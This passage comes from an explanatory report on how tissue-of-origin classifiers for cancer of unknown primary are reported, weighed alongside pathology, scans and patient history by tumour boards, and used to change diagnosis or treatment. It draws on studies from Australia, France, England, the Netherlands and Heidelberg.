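When several types score highly, the report shows the reasons for up to three of them. One tumour scored 0.78 for lymphoma and 0.75 for pilocytic astrocytoma, a brain tumour. The panels showed that it had lost the gene IGLL5, which is specific to lymphomas, so Nguyen and colleagues considered lymphoma the likely answer.

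Those two scores add up to more than 1, which could confuse anyone used to GPSai. CUPLR has a separate model for each cancer type, and each model only distinguishes its own type from everything else. The developers also calibrated each model separately, so the 0.78 for lymphoma isn't adjusted for the 0.75 the same tumour scored for another type. A board that reads the scores as shares of a single total will misunderstand them.

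A ranked list is most useful for cancers that models often confuse. In cross-validation, CUPLR's top answer was right for 52% of bile duct cancers, and one of its top two was right for 73%. If a report named only the top type, the board would see the wrong answer for about half of these cancers. Adding the second type would reduce the share of reports without the right answer to about a quarter.

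The explanations don't always help the team choose between two possible origins. One patient with CUP scored above 0.5 for both the uterus and the breast, and had mutations in PIK3CA and PTEN, which are common in both cancers. The explanations also add no new evidence, because the model has already used those features to calculate the score.

CUPLR is a research model that Nguyen and colleagues tested on stored data, and they propose its report for use in molecular tumour boards. They acknowledge that the output is very detailed, and the software can hide the middle and right panels. Whoever prepares the report therefore decides whether the board sees the reasons for a prediction or only the scores. OncoNPC, the gene-panel model applied to patients in Boston, is also a research model. Of the three, only GPSai's developers describe routine use.

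### When there is too little tumour in the sample

Normal cells in a biopsy can hide mutations, and they can also lead a classifier to predict the wrong origin. In a liver biopsy, for example, healthy liver cells could make a bowel cancer look more like a liver cancer.

Laboratories can deal with this by setting a minimum proportion of tumour. At Caris, a pathologist marks the area of the slide to be used, and at least 20% of it must be tumour. Caris doesn't sequence samples below that, so they get no prediction. *Pathologist-initiated whole genome and transcriptome sequencing demonstrates diagnostic utility* considered a CUPPA result only if sequencing suggested that at least 30% of the sample was tumour.

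A minimum tumour content excludes the worst samples, but it doesn't distinguish samples just above the minimum from the rest. A GPSai score of 0.92 could come from a sample that is 90% tumour or one that is 22% tumour. A board has good reason to ask which, since 78% of the second sample is normal tissue.

### How a GPSai result gets from the laboratory to the doctor

Doctors would typically order GPSai only for CUP, but Caris runs it on every tumour, so some doctors receive a prediction they didn't request for a patient whose diagnosis seemed settled.

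When a prediction reaches the reporting cut-off, a pathologist considers whether to open a "critical value discrepancy", Caris's term for a formal flag that the result matters for the diagnosis. The pathologist can do this when GPSai predicts a cancer type for a patient with CUP, or when its prediction differs from the cancer type already diagnosed. The score should be about 0.90 or higher, but the reviewing pathologist chooses the exact threshold.

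What happens next depends on the score and on whether other evidence supports it, such as stains or scans.

| Submitted diagnosis | GPSai result | What the laboratory usually does |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 0.90 or more, with other evidence to prove it | Updates the diagnosis, the biomarker tests, and the drugs and trials listed |
| CUP | 0.90 or more without such proof, or several results all below 0.90 | Reports the result and lets the ordering doctor request a change of diagnosis |
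| A named cancer | 0 for that cancer, or 0.90 or more for a different one | Orders tests to confirm or refute the prediction |
| A named cancer | A weaker disagreement | Reports the result and lets the ordering doctor request a change of diagnosis |

These steps leave a lot to the pathologist, who chooses the threshold for the flag and judges whether the other evidence is good enough. Convincing evidence can sometimes support a diagnosis even when the score is lower. This discretion lets a pathologist hold back a high score that makes no sense for the patient, but it also means that two patients with a score of 0.88 could get different reports because different pathologists reviewed their cases.

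Most predictions for CUP seem to reach the doctor without a flag. Between March and October 2024, pathologists flagged 957 discrepancies among 80,308 profiled cases. At least 300 of these concerned patients with a named cancer, since that many diagnoses were later changed, so at most 657 concerned CUP. GPSai made predictions for 3,159 CUP cases over the same months, so at least 2,502, or about four in five, went out without a flag.

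Some of them must have scored between 0.55 and 0.90, and pathologists may have chosen not to flag others. The published figures don't show how many cases fall into each group. Ghani and colleagues also can't say what the final diagnosis was in these cases. So for most CUP patients who get a GPSai prediction, the ordering doctor decides whether to act on it, ask for more tests, take it to a tumour board or ignore it.

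### Sending the result through a board first

The ordering doctor is usually an oncologist. When Caris surveyed doctors who had received a flagged result, most of the 97 replies came from oncologists or other treating doctors, and only three came from pathologists. An oncologist knows the patient and the scans, but may be less able than a pathologist to judge whether the stains fit the prediction. Caris's procedure does not require anyone to bring the two doctors together.

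SUPER-NEXT, an Australian study, did this for every result. It recruited 203 patients with CUP at 12 sites over 18 months. Specialists selected and interpreted the molecular findings that mattered, and the reports then went through a molecular tumour board to the treating doctor and the pathologists.

The researchers ran CUPPA on the 107 of 203 patients whose tumours were suitable for whole-genome and RNA sequencing. CUPPA made a high-likelihood prediction for about half of them, so only around a quarter of the patients in the study had a strong prediction for the board to discuss. For the other patients, the board had a gene panel, a weaker prediction or no molecular result.

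The findings of the pathologist-initiated sequencing study also went to a molecular tumour board, where the clinical team, the pathologists and the scientists who had curated the results settled the diagnosis together. Beauchamp and colleagues similarly consider the ideal in CUP to be a single report that integrates all the diagnostic findings, followed by discussion at a molecular tumour board.

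A curated report is probably safer than a score sent straight to one doctor, because several people can notice that a prediction doesn't fit. But it takes longer, and if the curators leave out a weak second prediction, the board can't discuss it.

France has gone furthest in organising this nationally. *Management and survival of patients with cancer of unknown primary* (Dupain, Jacquin and colleagues, 2025) describes a board that has met by video since 2020 and takes cases from across the country. The board discusses each patient at two meetings. At the first, the experts check whether the patient really has CUP and recommend further tests. At the second, they discuss the results and suggest a diagnosis and a treatment.

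The first meeting is useful even before any new test. Of 277 patients whom doctors referred as having cancer of unknown primary (CUP), the board concluded that 31 (11%) did not have it. Expert review of the existing evidence was enough for them, and an origin classifier might only have complicated matters.

### The English blood test

On 30 November 2026, NHS England announced a national blood test for CUP. About 4,000 patients a year could be eligible, according to its *NHS rolls out world-first blood testing for ‘mystery’ cancers*. The test analyses fragments of tumour DNA in the blood, and hospitals have been able to order it since July.

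Here, the board discusses the patient before the cancer doctor arranges the test. The Genomics Education Programme's *Presentation*, guidance for NHS staff, adds that this discussion must confirm the diagnosis of cancer of unknown primary (CUP), and that patients with only the provisional label "malignancy of unknown origin" are not eligible. Patients must also be reasonably fit and not on treatment.

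Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's request form, *ctDNA testing Cancer of Unknown Primary (CUP)*, has a box for the doctor to tick if the patient meets the criteria. The laboratory therefore seems to rely on the doctor and the local team to decide who should be tested.

NHS England promises "vital clues" about where a cancer began, but it doesn't mention a classifier. The best evidence on how doctors obtain those clues comes from CUP-COMP, a British trial of blood and tissue testing with a national molecular tumour board. *A prospective national precision medicine trial evaluating the feasibility of blood-based molecular* (Conway, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 117 patients who joined between June 2021 and February 2023.

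The CUP-COMP trial's board met online once a month. Clinical scientists from a genomic laboratory in Manchester first judged which mutations were likely to matter. They then discussed these mutations with the treating oncologists and other hospital staff, looking for drug targets and for patterns that pointed to a primary site. Conway and colleagues describe no origin classifier and leave computing the tissue of origin from the whole genome to future work.

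For example, three patients had a fusion of the gene FGFR2, which strongly suggests cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver. The fusion supported that diagnosis in all three and gave them access to drugs approved for bile duct cancer with this fusion. NHS England describes another participant, a man of 58 with a lump in his shoulder, whose blood and tissue tests helped doctors identify melanoma.

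Such clear clues were uncommon, though. Doctors confirmed or suspected a primary site in 41 of the 117 patients, but mutations led to or supported a new suspicion in only eight. Conway and colleagues call for guidelines on how to interpret combinations of mutations. Without them, two boards could draw different conclusions from the same list. A classifier would at least give both the same answer, and its developers could measure how often it was right in cancers of known origin. Experts can also use the scans and the patient's history, but CUP-COMP didn't measure how accurate their readings were.

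Adding an existing classifier to the English blood test would not be simple. Flash.gr's *Η εξέταση αίματος που μπορεί να αποκαλύψει από πού ξεκίνησε ο όγκος*, a Greek news report based on Sky News, describes a test that looks for mutations in more than 300 genes, whereas CUPPA and CUPLR need the whole genome. In CUP-COMP, whole-genome sequencing required a fresh biopsy and succeeded in only 17 patients, while blood profiling at the start of the trial succeeded in 109 of 117.

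A successful blood test can still give little information about the tumour. In about a third of the CUP-COMP patients, less than 1% of the DNA in the sample came from the tumour. The test reported a potentially useful mutation in 27.5% of these patients, compared with 75.4% of those with more tumour DNA. Blood samples can also contain mutations from ageing blood cells that are unrelated to the cancer. A board unused to reading blood results could mistake one of these for a tumour mutation, or take a report with no useful mutations as evidence that the tumour has none.

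### Time and attendance

In CUP-COMP, the laboratory took an average of 15 days to report on a blood sample, and the board discussed the report a median of 20 days later, for a total of about five weeks. The board discussed 35 of 109 cases more than 31 days after the report, and one patient waited 164 days. Conway and colleagues consider these longer delays appropriate, because either the test had found nothing or the patient had become too ill for the discussion to matter. But some of the patients who became too ill might have benefited from an earlier discussion.

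The French board was slower, with a median of three months between its two meetings. Of the 246 patients with confirmed CUP, 42 died before they could have the extra tests. At the second meeting, the board had results for only 64% of the pathology tests and 48% of the molecular tests it had recommended. Dupain and colleagues blame delays in getting consent, a lack of tissue, poor coordination and slow sequencing in some centres. They say waiting times tended to fall as the board met more often.

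Boards rarely publish how many minutes they spend on each patient, but their caseloads give a rough idea. By 2023, the French board was taking on about 12 new patients a month. It met every two weeks, so each meeting covered about six new patients, plus those returning for their second discussion. Each meeting needed at least eight experts: two oncologists, two pathologists, two geneticists and two medical biologists. CUP-COMP's board discussed about five patients a month.

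In a survey of 44 specialists who took part in the CUP-COMP board or a similar national one, about a third had trouble attending regularly because the meetings were not part of their job plans. The boards' advice came back in time for treatment decisions in only 38% of cases with blood samples and 47% of those with tissue. For blood, the main limits were how often the boards met and how many cases they could take, rather than the speed of the laboratory.

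The national blood test could make it much worse. Testing all 4,000 eligible patients would produce more than 330 results a month, over 60 times as many as the CUP-COMP board discussed. NHS England doesn't describe a national board to interpret them. The CUP Foundation, a patient charity, welcomes the new testing but expects "all sorts of implementation challenges". Only 17 of the 44 specialists in the survey recommended sending every patient to a molecular tumour board after profiling. Many results will therefore probably go to local teams that see few cases of CUP.

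### Does the team form its own view first?

The order in which people see the evidence could affect how they read it. A pathologist who knows that a model has predicted pancreatic cancer may find it harder to judge an ambiguous stain independently.

The hospital submits a diagnosis to Caris before GPSai makes its prediction, so there is a record of what the doctors thought beforehand. But for a patient with CUP, that record may show little more than that the primary is unknown. The record may be equally limited in England, where the local team must confirm CUP before ordering the blood test but can do so without writing down which sites it considers most likely.

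The French study comes closest to showing what doctors thought before the first meeting. Dupain and colleagues report that local doctors suspected a particular origin in 130 of the 246 patients and had no specific suspicion in the other 116. Molecular evidence had informed some of these views, because about half of the patients had already had DNA sequencing and a quarter RNA sequencing.

The national experts then discussed all the new results at the second meeting. For 91 patients, these included the output of TransCUPtomics, a classifier that uses gene activity. It made a prediction with high or moderate confidence for 66 of them, and the board's final diagnosis agreed in 36 (55%). The experts didn't accept every prediction, but the 36 agreements aren't independent confirmation of the classifier, because the board had seen its predictions before reaching a diagnosis.

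## How is a prediction combined with pathology, scans and the patient's history?

Laboratories and hospitals that use origin predictions generally want a score above some cut-off and other evidence that points to the same cancer before they change a diagnosis. They disagree about how much other evidence a high score needs and about what to do with a lower one. None publishes a formula for combining the evidence, so people mostly weigh it using their own judgement.

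### How much support does a high score need?

Under its reporting procedure, Caris usually changes a CUP diagnosis only when the GPSai score is 0.90 or more and independent evidence supports it. Otherwise, Caris leaves the choice to the treating doctor. The evidence must not have been among the model's inputs. Ghani and colleagues count scans, diagnostic stains, gene fusions typical of one cancer, viruses, and patterns of DNA damage from sunlight and tobacco as independent evidence. For example, a TMPRSS2–ERG fusion in the tumour would be good support for a high prostate cancer score.

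The company looked for viruses, fusions and damage patterns in tumours where GPSai disagreed with the submitted diagnosis. The findings supported GPSai more often than they supported the submitted diagnosis. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often GPSai is right in tumours without these features.

Researchers in Melbourne set a stricter rule in *Pathologist-initiated whole genome and transcriptome sequencing demonstrates diagnostic utility*, published in October 2025. Pathologists at a cancer centre there selected tumours they could not classify after an average of 25 stains each. The team sequenced the DNA and RNA of 45 of these tumours and ran CUPPA. They counted a CUPPA score of 80% or more as high confidence, but if CUPPA's prediction was the only evidence for a diagnosis, they recorded the case as non-diagnostic, however high the score.

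Three of the researchers then agreed on a category for each case. The D categories count as diagnoses and the N categories do not.

| Category | What sequencing added to the earlier evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Strong support for an established diagnosis | 26 |
| D2 | A shorter list of possibilities, which other information such as an old biopsy then settled | 4 |
| D3 and D4 | Support for a tumour type so new that only small studies (D3) or case reports (D4) describe it | 5 |
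| N1 | At least one possibility ruled out, but no definite diagnosis | 9 |
| N2 | Little or no change | 1 |

The team therefore reached a diagnosis in 35 of 45 cases (78%). In five of the other ten, CUPPA confidently predicted one of the diagnoses that the pathologists were still considering, but the team did not accept a high score alone as enough for a diagnosis. One of these tumours could have been a histiocytic sarcoma (a rare cancer of immune cells) or a carcinoma of the head and neck. CUPPA predicted the carcinoma, but no other evidence favoured it, so the case remained undiagnosed.

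The 78% is weak evidence about CUP, because in 42 of the 45 patients the pathologists thought the tumour was or might be a primary. They mostly wanted to know what kind of tumour it was.

Missing features also counted as evidence. A man of 46 had a tumour under the skin of his buttock that stained like a melanoma, but he had no melanoma on the skin and none of the usual melanoma mutations. Sequencing found mutations in the genes GNAQ and SF3B1, but not the sunlight damage that melanomas of the skin often carry. The absence of that damage would have counted against melanoma on its own, but together with the mutations and the tumour's position, it led the team to conclude that the tumour was a melanoma that had grown out of a blue naevus, a kind of deep mole.

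The Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam has used whole-genome sequencing in routine care since 2021. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* (van Putten, Snaebjornsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 123 of the institute's patients with cancer of unknown primary (CUP). Before sequencing, the doctors used the scans, endoscopy, blood markers, history and stains to work out which diagnoses were still possible. Afterwards, they checked whether CUPPA's prediction matched one of those diagnoses, did not fit the patient, or gave no useful information.

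CUPPA made a confident prediction, with a score of at least 0.80, in 60 of the 123 patients. In 17 more, the score was lower, but doctors reached a conclusive diagnosis by combining the prediction with existing radiology, nuclear medicine or endoscopy findings. In total, 77 patients (63%) received a diagnosis. A simple cut-off at 0.80 would have excluded the predictions used in more than a fifth of those diagnoses.

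The 77 diagnoses include all 60 confident predictions. The published totals do not show how many of these predictions had supporting evidence besides the score, which the Melbourne team would have wanted to know. The doctors could reject a prediction that did not fit the patient, but van Putten and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

One result suggests some caution about the 77. Only one of 23 patients whose CUP turned out to be non-small cell lung cancer had a biomarker that could guide treatment, compared with 91 of 150 patients who had that diagnosis from the start. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the 150 were already taking targeted drugs and had sequencing to look for resistance. Van Putten and colleagues ask whether lung cancers that present as CUP are a separate subgroup. They may be, but a few wrong predictions would also widen the gap.

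### How far should one prediction move the team?

The value of a prediction depends on how likely that cancer was beforehand. Suppose that a cancer must have started in site A or site B. A tool calls site B in 90% of the cancers that began in B, and in 10% of those that began in A. (The numbers are invented, and real patients usually have more than two possible sites.)

If the scans and history put the chance that a cancer began in B at 30%, then out of 1,000 such patients, 300 have a cancer from B and 700 have one from A. The tool correctly predicts B in 270 of these patients and wrongly predicts it in 70. So 270 of its 340 predictions of B are right, and a prediction of B raises the chance of B from 30% to 79%.

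In other patients, B looked unlikely, with a chance of only 5%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 50 have a cancer from B and 950 have one from A. The tool correctly predicts B in 45 and wrongly predicts it in 95, so only 45 of its 140 predictions of B (32%) are right. The tool is as accurate as before, but many more patients now have a cancer from A that it could wrongly assign to B.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The tool predicts B nine times as often when B is true as when A is true, so a prediction of B multiplies the odds of B by nine, a factor called the likelihood ratio. Odds of 5 to 95 become 45 to 95, which is again a probability of 32%.

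A is still more likely than B. But B's probability has risen more than sixfold, to 32%, so a test that could confirm B may be worth doing.

The method's weak point is the starting estimate, on which two experienced doctors could reasonably differ. With this tool, a team that starts at 20% ends at 69%, and a team that starts at 40% ends at 86%, though both would probably investigate site B. The calculation matters most for unlikely sites, where people are most tempted to think a 90% accurate tool means a 90% chance that the cancer began there.

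### A score is not pure evidence

The example used a tool that only names a site. Most classifiers instead give a score that already reflects how common each cancer was in the training data. If a team then adds its own view of which cancers are common, it counts their frequency twice.

To avoid this, the team would have to remove the effect of the training mix before applying its own estimate. Suppose a well-calibrated model scores site B at 0.90 and site A at 0.10, which is odds of nine to one. If the two cancers were equally common in training, the whole factor of nine comes from the tumour. If B was three times as common as A in training, a factor of three comes from the mix and only the remaining factor of three comes from the tumour. For the patient whose chance of B was 5%, a factor of three raises it to 14%, while a factor of nine would raise it to 32%.

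Few boards could do this calculation in a meeting. They would need the number of training tumours of each type, and the calculation is harder with 40 types than with two. But they can easily remember that when a model learned mostly from common cancers, part of a high score for a common cancer reflects how common it was in the training data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example, the tool's prediction raised the probability that the patient's cancer began at site B from 5% to 32%. The pathologist now adds a stain that, like the tool, is positive in 90% of cancers from B and 10% of cancers from A.

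Of every 1,400 calls of this kind, 450 are right and 950 are wrong. If the stain's errors are independent of the tool's, it will be positive for 405 of the right calls and 95 of the wrong ones. A positive stain then raises the chance of B to 405 in 500, or 81%.

But suppose the stain shows the protein made by a gene the model has already used, so that it is positive whenever the tool predicts B. It is then positive in all 1,400 patients, of whom 450 have a cancer from B, so the chance stays at 32%. A team that treats the stain as new evidence of equal strength will put the chance at 81% and feel more confident because the two methods agree.

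Most real stains fall between these extremes. If the stain were positive in 80% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, the chance of B would rise to 49%. To find out where a given stain falls, someone would have to test it in tumours the model has already classified, including many it classified wrongly.

Whether a finding is new depends on which data the model used. GPSai relies mainly on gene activity, while CUPPA relies on mutations when it has no RNA data.

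| Finding | Beside a GPSai score | Beside a CUPPA score from DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, endoscopy or an earlier cancer | New | New |
| Stain for a protein | Overlaps with gene activity | Mostly new |
| Fusion typical of one cancer | Mostly new | Already used |
| Virus in the tumour | Mostly new | Already used |
| Sunlight or tobacco damage | Mostly new | Already used |
| The patient's sex | Already used | Already used |

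Ghani and colleagues state that none of the evidence they used to confirm GPSai's predictions had entered the model "directly or indirectly". This seems too strong for stains, because both stains and GPSai reflect gene activity, and the genes behind the common diagnostic stains are very probably among those that GPSai measures. Fusions and viruses can also alter gene activity, although less predictably.

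A stain is still useful because the pathologist can see under the microscope whether the tumour cells themselves have taken it up, whereas RNA from a crushed sample comes from a mix of tumour and normal tissue. A stain is therefore a good check for contamination from normal tissue, but a weaker check on whether the tumour's own gene activity is misleading.

DNA sequencing and protein stains can also provide overlapping evidence. In the Melbourne study, staining showed that four tumours had lost either the INI1 or BRG1 protein, and sequencing found a damaging mutation in the matching gene in all four. Each result supports the accuracy of the other, but both reflect the same change in the tumour.

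Improving a model can also shorten the list of new findings. Ghani and colleagues suggest adding mutational signatures, which are patterns of DNA damage, to GPSai because they so often supported its predictions. This might well make GPSai more accurate, particularly for squamous cancers. But tobacco damage could then no longer confirm a prediction of lung cancer, because the model would already have used it.

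The case of the woman with suspected endometrial cancer shows this difference. Her tumour had KRAS and TP53 mutations and a fusion involving FGFR3, but CUPPA uses driver mutations and fusions, so a board could not count them as further evidence on top of its 0.996. Garcia Dutton and colleagues report that the pathologist found an early form of serous cancer in the lining of her womb but none in her fallopian tubes. CUPPA had no access to the microscope slide, so these findings added new evidence to its prediction, but they were also why the pathologist had already favoured the endometrium.

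### DNA and RNA in the same patients

If stains and gene activity give overlapping information, DNA ought to help more than gene activity in patients whose stains failed to show where the cancer began. Posner, Prall and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of DNA sequencing and gene expression profiling*, tested both methods in 215 Australians with cancer of unknown primary (CUP).

A pathologist first reviewed each patient's reports, and an oncologist reviewed the clinical data. In 49 patients, the primary had since emerged or the existing evidence already pointed to a likely one. The other 166 remained unresolved. The researchers then used an RNA test that classified tumours into 18 classes, and a DNA panel covering 386 genes. To interpret a mutation, they looked up how common it was in each of 22 cancer types in a database of 77,058 tumours.

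DNA features supported a particular origin in 51 of the 166 unresolved patients (31%). The RNA test was useful in 21 (13%), including 16 whose DNA was also informative. Molecular evidence, including viruses, supported an origin in 61 patients (37%).

The RNA test made a medium- or high-confidence prediction for most of the unresolved tumours it could measure (82 of 146), but Posner and colleagues found only about a quarter of these predictions useful. Nearly a third of the predictions were for squamous cancer, which can start in many organs. For two patients, the test predicted lung cancer, but their DNA test had failed and neither the stains nor the clinical findings gave enough support. The researchers left both cases unresolved, much as the Melbourne rule would require.

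Some mutations are also much stronger evidence of origin than others. In the database, the odds of finding an IDH1 mutation were 32 times as high in bile duct cancer as in other cancers, while the odds of finding a KRAS mutation were only 2.1 times as high in lung cancer as in other cancers. A report that lists both as "supporting" an origin does not show this difference.

In the bile duct cases, three weaker and fairly separate clues supported the same diagnosis. Eight tumours had mutations in genes such as BAP1 or IDH1 that suggested bile duct cancer inside the liver. Seven of these patients had a mass in the liver. None of the eight tumours had a KRAS mutation, which about 90% of pancreatic cancers have, and this made pancreatic cancer, the most likely alternative, less likely.

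This comparison doesn't settle the question for newer classifiers. The main RNA test measured 225 genes, far fewer than GPSai does. The researchers also decided which DNA features counted as support, with no known primary to check against. The database linked 171 genes to at least one cancer type, so someone searching a tumour's mutations has many chances to find one that seems to fit.

One prediction in the study was outweighed by other evidence. Three tumours stained positive for CDX2, a bowel marker, and the RNA test classified one of them as colorectal with a score of 0.9, consistent with the stain. But all three had the kind of DNA damage that tobacco causes, along with mutations typical of lung cancer. Posner and colleagues concluded that they were probably a rare kind of lung cancer that resembles bowel cancer.

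No primary was found in the lung to confirm this conclusion. If it is right, the case is a real example of double counting, because the CDX2 stain and the RNA test agreed only by reflecting the same misleading gene activity. A board that took them as two separate findings might have treated the patient for bowel cancer. The prediction was overruled on DNA evidence, rather than on a scan or the patient's history.

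### Brain tumours and the integrated diagnosis

Pathologists have dealt with this kind of conflict longest in brain tumours. Doctors already know that the tumour is in the brain, so the question is usually what type it is. In *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the methylation patterns of 2,801 samples. It chooses among 82 classes of tumour and nine of normal or reactive tissue. They calibrated its scores and required at least 0.9 for a match.

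Pathologists diagnosed 1,104 tumours by ordinary methods without seeing the classifier's results for the same tumours. The classifier gave a score of at least 0.9 in 977 cases. It agreed with the pathologist in 838 of these and disagreed in 139.

The team re-examined all 139 conflicting cases, using further tests such as gene sequencing, and changed the diagnosis to match the classifier in 129. It could not explain the conflict in the other ten, so it kept the pathologist's diagnosis and labelled the classifier's result a "misleading profile". These ten cases are the clearest record of a team keeping an ordinary pathology diagnosis over a confident molecular prediction, although it did so by default.

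The classifier was probably right more often than the pathologists, but the score of 129 to 10 may overstate its advantage. The team re-examined only the disagreements, so it would have missed any error that the pathologist and the classifier shared. The reviewers also had a specific alternative in front of them. And many of the cases were rare or difficult ones referred by other hospitals, on which pathologists make more mistakes than usual.

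More fundamentally, CUP may not follow the same course as brain tumours because the origin of a CUP is a place in the body. A tumour can have every molecular feature of a bowel cancer and still have started in the lung. By contrast, the official classification now defines some brain tumours partly by their molecular features, so a molecular test can show that the old diagnosis was wrong by definition.

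The hospital in Heidelberg has used the classifier routinely since 2015. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the hospital's pathologists work, based on experience with more than 2,000 cases. They combine the microscope and molecular findings into a single "integrated diagnosis", which the World Health Organization had recently introduced for brain tumours.

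The pathologists treat 0.9 as a flexible threshold. The developers chose it because it lies between 0.84, which gave the best balance between missed and false matches, and 0.96, which gave the fewest false matches. The pathologists would probably accept a score as low as 0.84 if no other evidence strongly contradicted it. They treat a score between 0.5 and 0.84 as a hint and look for a specific finding to test it. For example, a score of 0.75 for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma would lead them to check the BRAF gene, which is often mutated in that tumour. They generally ignore scores below 0.5, unless the sample contains little tumour, which lowers every score.

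The pathologists also have a rule for overruling the model. Oligodendroglioma, by definition, has lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. When a sample contains few tumour cells, the classifier's scores tend to shift towards astrocytoma, a related tumour. If the chromosome pattern shows these losses, the pathologists diagnose oligodendroglioma even when astrocytoma scores higher, and they check two other markers to be safe. This rule is more useful than a general instruction to use judgement because it specifies a known error and the evidence that corrects it. CUP boards could write similar rules for cases such as bowel-like lung cancers.

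The approach has since spread. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors* (2025) describes a Korean classifier and separates the model's output from a final step called "Decisions", where doctors combine it with the histology, stains, sequencing and clinical information. According to *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (2025), a company now supplies the Heidelberg classifier, and the classifier's developers have added many thousands of reference tumours.

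Judgement is still needed, even with more data. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* (2025) applied a recent version of the classifier to 182 brain tumours in children. The classifier labelled 19 of the samples as normal or control tissue. It gave 135 of the remaining 163 (83%) a score of 0.9 or more, leaving about one in six without a confident match.

### When the model and the pathologist disagree

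If a pathologist thinks a tumour came from the bowel but a model gives the kidney a score of 0.95, the team should check whether the laboratory tested the right tissue before debating the biology.

In Heidelberg, the staff compare the patient's recorded sex with the sex inferred from the sample's data, since a mismatch may mean that two samples were swapped. They also check whether two samples from one batch share an unusual gene amplification, which would suggest that DNA from one has contaminated the other. They find such contamination in about one case in 300. If a result is surprising, they generally extract DNA again from the original tissue block and repeat the test.

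A second result from the same tube does not protect against a sample mix-up. The Heidelberg method obtains both the methylation pattern and the chromosome losses from one test. Capper and colleagues reasonably treat these as independent clues to the diagnosis, but both will be wrong if the tube holds the wrong patient's DNA. A new stain on the original block would reveal the mix-up more reliably.

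The team should also check how much of the sample was tumour, because the classifier misclassified 19 children's samples as normal tissue.

If the sample is sound, the next step is usually a stain that distinguishes between the two candidate origins. One patient in Posner and colleagues' study had a tumour that looked colorectal under the microscope, but the RNA test predicted kidney with high confidence. The tumour had mutations in NF2 and SMARCA4 and none of the mutations usual in colorectal cancer. A stain for PAX8, a kidney marker, might have settled the question, but no tissue was left, so the researchers withdrew the colorectal diagnosis and moved the patient to the unresolved group.

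One suggestion is that when tissue is short, it may be better to do the genomic test first and use the result to choose the stains, instead of using up the sample on a long panel of them. That makes sense for finding where the cancer began, although the pathologist would already know the prediction when reading the stains.

A PAX8 stain would also have overlapped with the RNA test. Two other patients with probable kidney cancer had both a positive PAX8 stain and high PAX8 gene activity. The gene activity helps show that the stain worked, but it adds little evidence that the cancer began in the kidney, and the mutations are better additional evidence for that.

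A radiologist can recheck the old scans for signs of cancer in the predicted organ, which costs almost nothing and uses no tissue. A small kidney lesion that seemed unimportant in the first report may seem more significant once a model has predicted kidney cancer. But kidneys often contain harmless lesions, and a radiologist told where to look will find more of them. A lesion described before the prediction is therefore stronger evidence than one found because of it.

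The patient's history may be more decisive if a hospital has kept tissue from an earlier cancer, because it can be compared with the new tumour. Another patient in the Australian study had been treated for a Wilms' tumour, a kidney cancer that mostly affects children, more than 20 years before the new metastasis. Both tumours had the same FGFR1 mutation, which confirmed a recurrence. Among the 49 patients whose cancer's origin the researchers could establish or infer without molecular tests, 17 had had cancer before, and in eight of them the same cancer had probably returned. Asking about earlier cancers and finding the stored tissue may therefore help some patients more than any classifier.

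Another biopsy makes most sense when the first sample held too little tumour, and the Heidelberg pathologists would discuss one in that case. It can also test whether a second metastasis gives the same result. The laboratory work need not add much delay, since van Putten and colleagues report a median of six working days from the sample's arrival to the sequencing report. The biopsy itself is harder to justify for someone who is already very ill, especially if both candidate cancers would be treated with the same chemotherapy.

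Sometimes the prediction and the other evidence still conflict after review. Capper and colleagues describe a brain tumour that looked like glioblastoma under the microscope but had the methylation profile of a pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma. It had no BRAF mutation, and its chromosomes fitted either diagnosis. The pathologists called it a malignant glioma, recorded both findings, and added a label for tumours that fit no existing category. In another case, a child's tumour matched a tumour of the pineal region both under the microscope and in the classifier, but it lay in a different part of the brain and did not touch the pineal region. The pathologists left open whether it was a known type in an unusual place or a new type.

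Recording both findings helps the oncologist more than forcing a choice, because it shows which treatments are still reasonable and which test might decide between them. It also lets a later team reopen the question when a better classifier appears. In Amsterdam, 46 of the 123 patients with CUP still had no definite diagnosis after sequencing. The hospital had follow-up information for 26 of them, 20 of whom went on to drug treatment.

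## How often does a prediction change the diagnosis or the treatment?

Published estimates range from under 1% to more than 80%. Most of the spread comes from what researchers counted and in which patients, though the tests also differ. Counting every pathologist whose opinion changed gives a far higher figure than counting patients who switched drugs.

### From opinion to treatment in Australia

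SUPER-NEXT, the Australian study that sent every result through a molecular tumour board, reported early findings in 2023. Pathologists said that whole-genome and RNA sequencing with CUPPA had affected their opinion in 86 of 107 cases and helped them settle on a single site in 68.

An effect on someone's opinion could be slight, since it presumably includes a pathologist becoming more confident in a diagnosis as well as one abandoning it. The 107 patients were also the ones with good enough tissue for the full test. The 86 patients for whom there was an effect make up only 42% of all 203 in the study.

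ESMO Daily Reporter's *Access to targeted treatments for patients with CUP is still an issue* covers a larger Australian study, presented in December 2025. All 251 patients had at least one genomic test after the standard work-up failed to find where their cancer began. The researchers reported a likely origin for 61% of patients who had whole-genome and RNA sequencing and for 43% of those who had only a gene panel. Clinicians saw some effect on treatment planning in two thirds of the patients, but treatment changed in far fewer.

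An older study, SUPER, recruited 449 Australians between 2013 and 2021. Their doctors filled in questionnaires before and after receiving the molecular results, and *Clinical impact of molecular profiling in the national prospective cohort* (Sivakumaran, White and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers.

| Source | What doctors reported | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER-NEXT | The result affected the pathologist's opinion | 86 of 107 | 80% |
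| ESMO Daily Reporter | The result had some impact on treatment planning | 165 of 251 | 66% |
| ESMO Daily Reporter | Treatment changed | 38 of 251 | 15% |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Management changed | 51 of 331 | 15% |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Management changed because of the likely origin | 17 of 331 | 5% |

The figures in these rows don't come from one group of patients followed from opinion to treatment. But the fall from 66% to 15% happened within a single study, so differences between patients can't explain it.

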